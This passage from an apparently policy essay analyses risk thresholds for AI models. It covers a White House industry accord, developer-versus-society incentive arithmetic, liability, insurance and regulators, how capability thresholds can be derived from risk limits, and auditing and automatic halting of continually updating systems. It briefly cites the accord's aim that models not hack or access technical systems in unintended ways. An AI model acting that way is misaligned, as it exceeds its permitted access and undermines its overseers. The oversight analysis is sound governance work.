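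The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the accord, which aims in part to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Read literally, this permits no such incidents, but the quoted passages give no probability, penalty or duty to stop. The auditor is to assess whether a company's controls work as intended, so the company could pass even if those controls left too much risk. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord establishes no common auditor or single way of testing.

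The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Their board committees should also meet by then. If all six companies adopted the same standards, these might become the first limits they share, but the companies would still have written them.

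The law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that voluntary commitments can shape what people expect of a reasonable company, even one that didn't sign. A court might therefore hold a developer to the accord after an accident, even though no regulator can enforce it beforehand.

### Why developers would choose a looser limit

Suppose the release of a model is worth $50 million to its developer and $80 million to society as a whole, including the developer. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model causes $100 billion in harm. The developer can lose at most $10 billion, because after that it is bankrupt. In millions of dollars, the expected results are

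developer: 50 − 10,000/1,000 = +40

society: 80 − 100,000/1,000 = −20

The developer expects to lose $10 million from an accident and goes ahead with the release, though society expects to lose $100 million. This can happen even when everyone is careful and honest. With these figures, the developer gains from releasing at any risk below 1 in 200 (50/10,000), while society gains only below 1 in 1,250 (80/100,000). A limit chosen by the developer would therefore allow more than six times as much risk as a limit based on society's gains and losses.

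Making developers pay for all the harm they cause would make them too cautious. A developer that had to pay the full $100 billion would release the model only if the risk was below 1 in 2,000, because it receives just $50 million of the $80 million benefit. It would therefore withhold some models that society would be better off having. It also couldn't pay $100 billion.

Insurance could supply some of the missing money. A fair premium for this release would be $100 million, which is more than the developer stands to gain, so compulsory insurance would stop the release. Insurers can also impose safety standards. In the nineteenth century, American insurers inspected the steam boilers they covered and could refuse those that looked unsafe. Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn what made them dangerous, but insurers have no such record for a rare AI disaster. They might exclude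 it from cover or go bankrupt along with the developer. The United States faced this problem with nuclear power, and in 1957 Congress limited the industry's liability for an accident. Operators now share a pool of roughly $16 billion, and Congress would have to deal with any greater loss.

Courts don't need to know the risk in advance, and they can hear from the people a system has hurt. In American negligence cases, some judges compare the cost of a precaution with the probability of the harm multiplied by its size, much as HSE does but without the bias towards safety. But courts decide years after the event, and only if the victim can show what caused the harm. A judgment can deter the next company, but it is little use as a limit on the risk of a disaster that nobody could compensate for.

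Regulators and legislatures can act beforehand and take everybody's losses into account. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set limits, because the harm falls on people outside the company. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues also distrusted companies acting alone. But regulators have their own incentives. If the risk in the example fell to 1 in 10,000, society would expect to gain $70 million from the release. An official who approved it might still lose his job after an accident, while hardly anybody would blame him for the lost benefit if he rejected it. Regulators may also depend on the company for information, or on politicians who want the industry to grow.

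The people exposed to a risk have the best claim to decide whether the benefits are worth it to them. They may also know things that an engineer doesn't, such as which ramps wheelchair users need. But they usually can't estimate the risk themselves, and it is hard to identify them when a model is used worldwide. British workers had seats on a committee, which can work for a group that has unions to represent it.

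Consultation is a weaker form of participation. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force' on AI* (2026) reports that the new federal task force will reach out to consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as companies. Those groups can raise concerns, but officials may ignore them.

### Using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds

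Koessler and colleagues accept that current risk estimates are too unreliable to decide by themselves whether a company may release a model. They propose using risk thresholds mainly to choose capability thresholds, which are easier to test. A regulator, or the company if no regulator does so, first sets an acceptable level of risk. Analysts then describe the steps by which a model could lead to harm and work out what ability would push the risk over that level. This ability becomes the capability threshold, and a model that reaches it needs more safeguards.

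An example with invented numbers shows how this might work. Suppose a regulator allows a model to add at most 0.01 city-wide blackouts a year. Analysts think that 20 groups a year will try to cause one, and that half of them would use the model. If the model raises each such group's chance of success by Δ, it adds

20 × 0.5 × Δ = 10Δ

blackouts a year, so Δ must stay at or below 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points. The developer would then look for test results that correspond to this much help and use them as its capability threshold. If safeguards stop nine out of ten groups from using the model, Δ may rise to 1 percentage point.

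The result in this example also depends heavily on how many groups are trying. If there are 200 rather than 20, the capability threshold is ten times too high. The developer's own tests will never reveal this error, since only an intelligence agency might know the number of groups.

One argument for risk thresholds is that they measure different dangers in the same units. A company that sets capability thresholds by intuition may accept far more risk from hacking than from biological weapons without realising it. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to see a risk estimate and then decide it is acceptable. And because the limit applies to the harm rather than the method of preventing it, developers can look for cheaper or better safeguards.

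But a company that must keep its estimated risk below a limit has a reason to estimate low. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate different steps. In the blackout example, one team could estimate the number of groups and another how much the model helps them, so that neither could easily adjust its answer to reach the desired total. They also want regulators to check the estimates, and perhaps make their own.

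They recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them. A company that exceeded one might have to notify its board or a regulator, or carry out more tests. This is sensible while risk estimates are poor, but it leaves room for the motivated reasoning that thresholds are supposed to prevent, because a company could dismiss an inconvenient estimate as unreliable.

Later work has mostly built on the proposal. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) also starts from a tolerated level of risk, but translates it into pairs of thresholds, one for what a model can do and one for how well the safeguards must then work. In the blackout example, a model that gave each group an extra 1 percentage point would need safeguards that stop at least 90% of the groups.

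### Four separate tasks

Deciding how much risk is acceptable involves at least four tasks: setting the limit, estimating the risk, checking the estimate, and ordering a halt. Different bodies can do these tasks, and in the older industries they usually do.

| System | Sets the limit | Estimates the risk | Checks the estimate | Can order a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British nuclear plant | Regulator | Operator | Regulator | Operator or regulator |
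| American airliner | Regulator | Manufacturer | Regulator, partly through the manufacturer's staff | Airline or regulator |
| Language model under the EU code | Developer | Developer | Outside evaluators and the EU's AI Office | Developer or European Commission |
| Language model under the White House accord | Developer | Developer | Auditor hired by the developer | Developer |

A good limit on risk does not protect people if the risk is badly estimated or checked. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the aircraft's nose down by moving part of its tail. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that the safety analysis Boeing gave the regulator assumed a movement of at most 0.6 degrees, and that Boeing later raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees, but that analysis still used the old figure. Two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Aviation's numerical limit had not been relaxed, but the estimate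 was out of date and the regulator had left much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. China grounded the 737 MAX two days before the United States did.

Boeing's engineers at least knew that they had changed the software, but a system that learns in use may change without anyone knowing. A system that updates every two hours has 4,380 versions a year, and in principle all four tasks have to be repeated for each version.

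Setting the limit is the easiest task to keep separate from the others, because a legislature or regulator can do it once and review it every few years. The limit should apply to the whole year rather than to each update, because the risk allowed for a single update could be too small to measure. If the public accepted a yearly 1 in 10,000 chance of some disaster, and the system updated about 4,400 times a year, each update's equal share would be about 1 in 44 million.

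The developer has to make the estimates, since only it can test a new version within two hours. It can automate the tests of what the system does, but the rest of the estimate is harder to automate. The number of groups trying to cause a blackout may change while the model stays the same, so analysts would have to revise the capability threshold from time to time, with help from the government.

An outside auditor couldn't examine all 4,380 versions in depth, but could learn a lot from a random sample. If 5% of the versions had a fault that the developer's tests missed, an auditor who examined five versions a month for a year, 60 in all, would have a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty version. The auditor would need saved copies of the versions and tests that the developer hadn't seen. Sampling is more useful for revealing inadequate testing than for stopping a faulty update, because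 users might already have had the update for weeks by the time the auditor found the fault.

Halting has to be faster than that. A system that updated every two hours would have changed again during OpenAI's delay in stopping its training run in September 2026. A halt should therefore happen automatically when a test result crosses a limit that people agreed on beforehand. The developer of a learning system can stop the learning and restore the last version that passed, without switching the system off. This disrupts users little, so the developer can tolerate many false alarms. A robot already in the middle of a road may not be able to wait safely for the earlier version to be restored, and would need a separate way to stop.

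The decision to resume learning can be slower and involve more people. It raises the same conflict of interest as the release example, because the developer gains from resuming while others bear most of the possible loss. A regulator could require its consent before learning resumes, without having to approve thousands of routine updates. A city could do the same for delivery robots. Glendale can cancel its agreements on 30 days' notice, but a robot policy that updated every two hours would change 360 times in that period.
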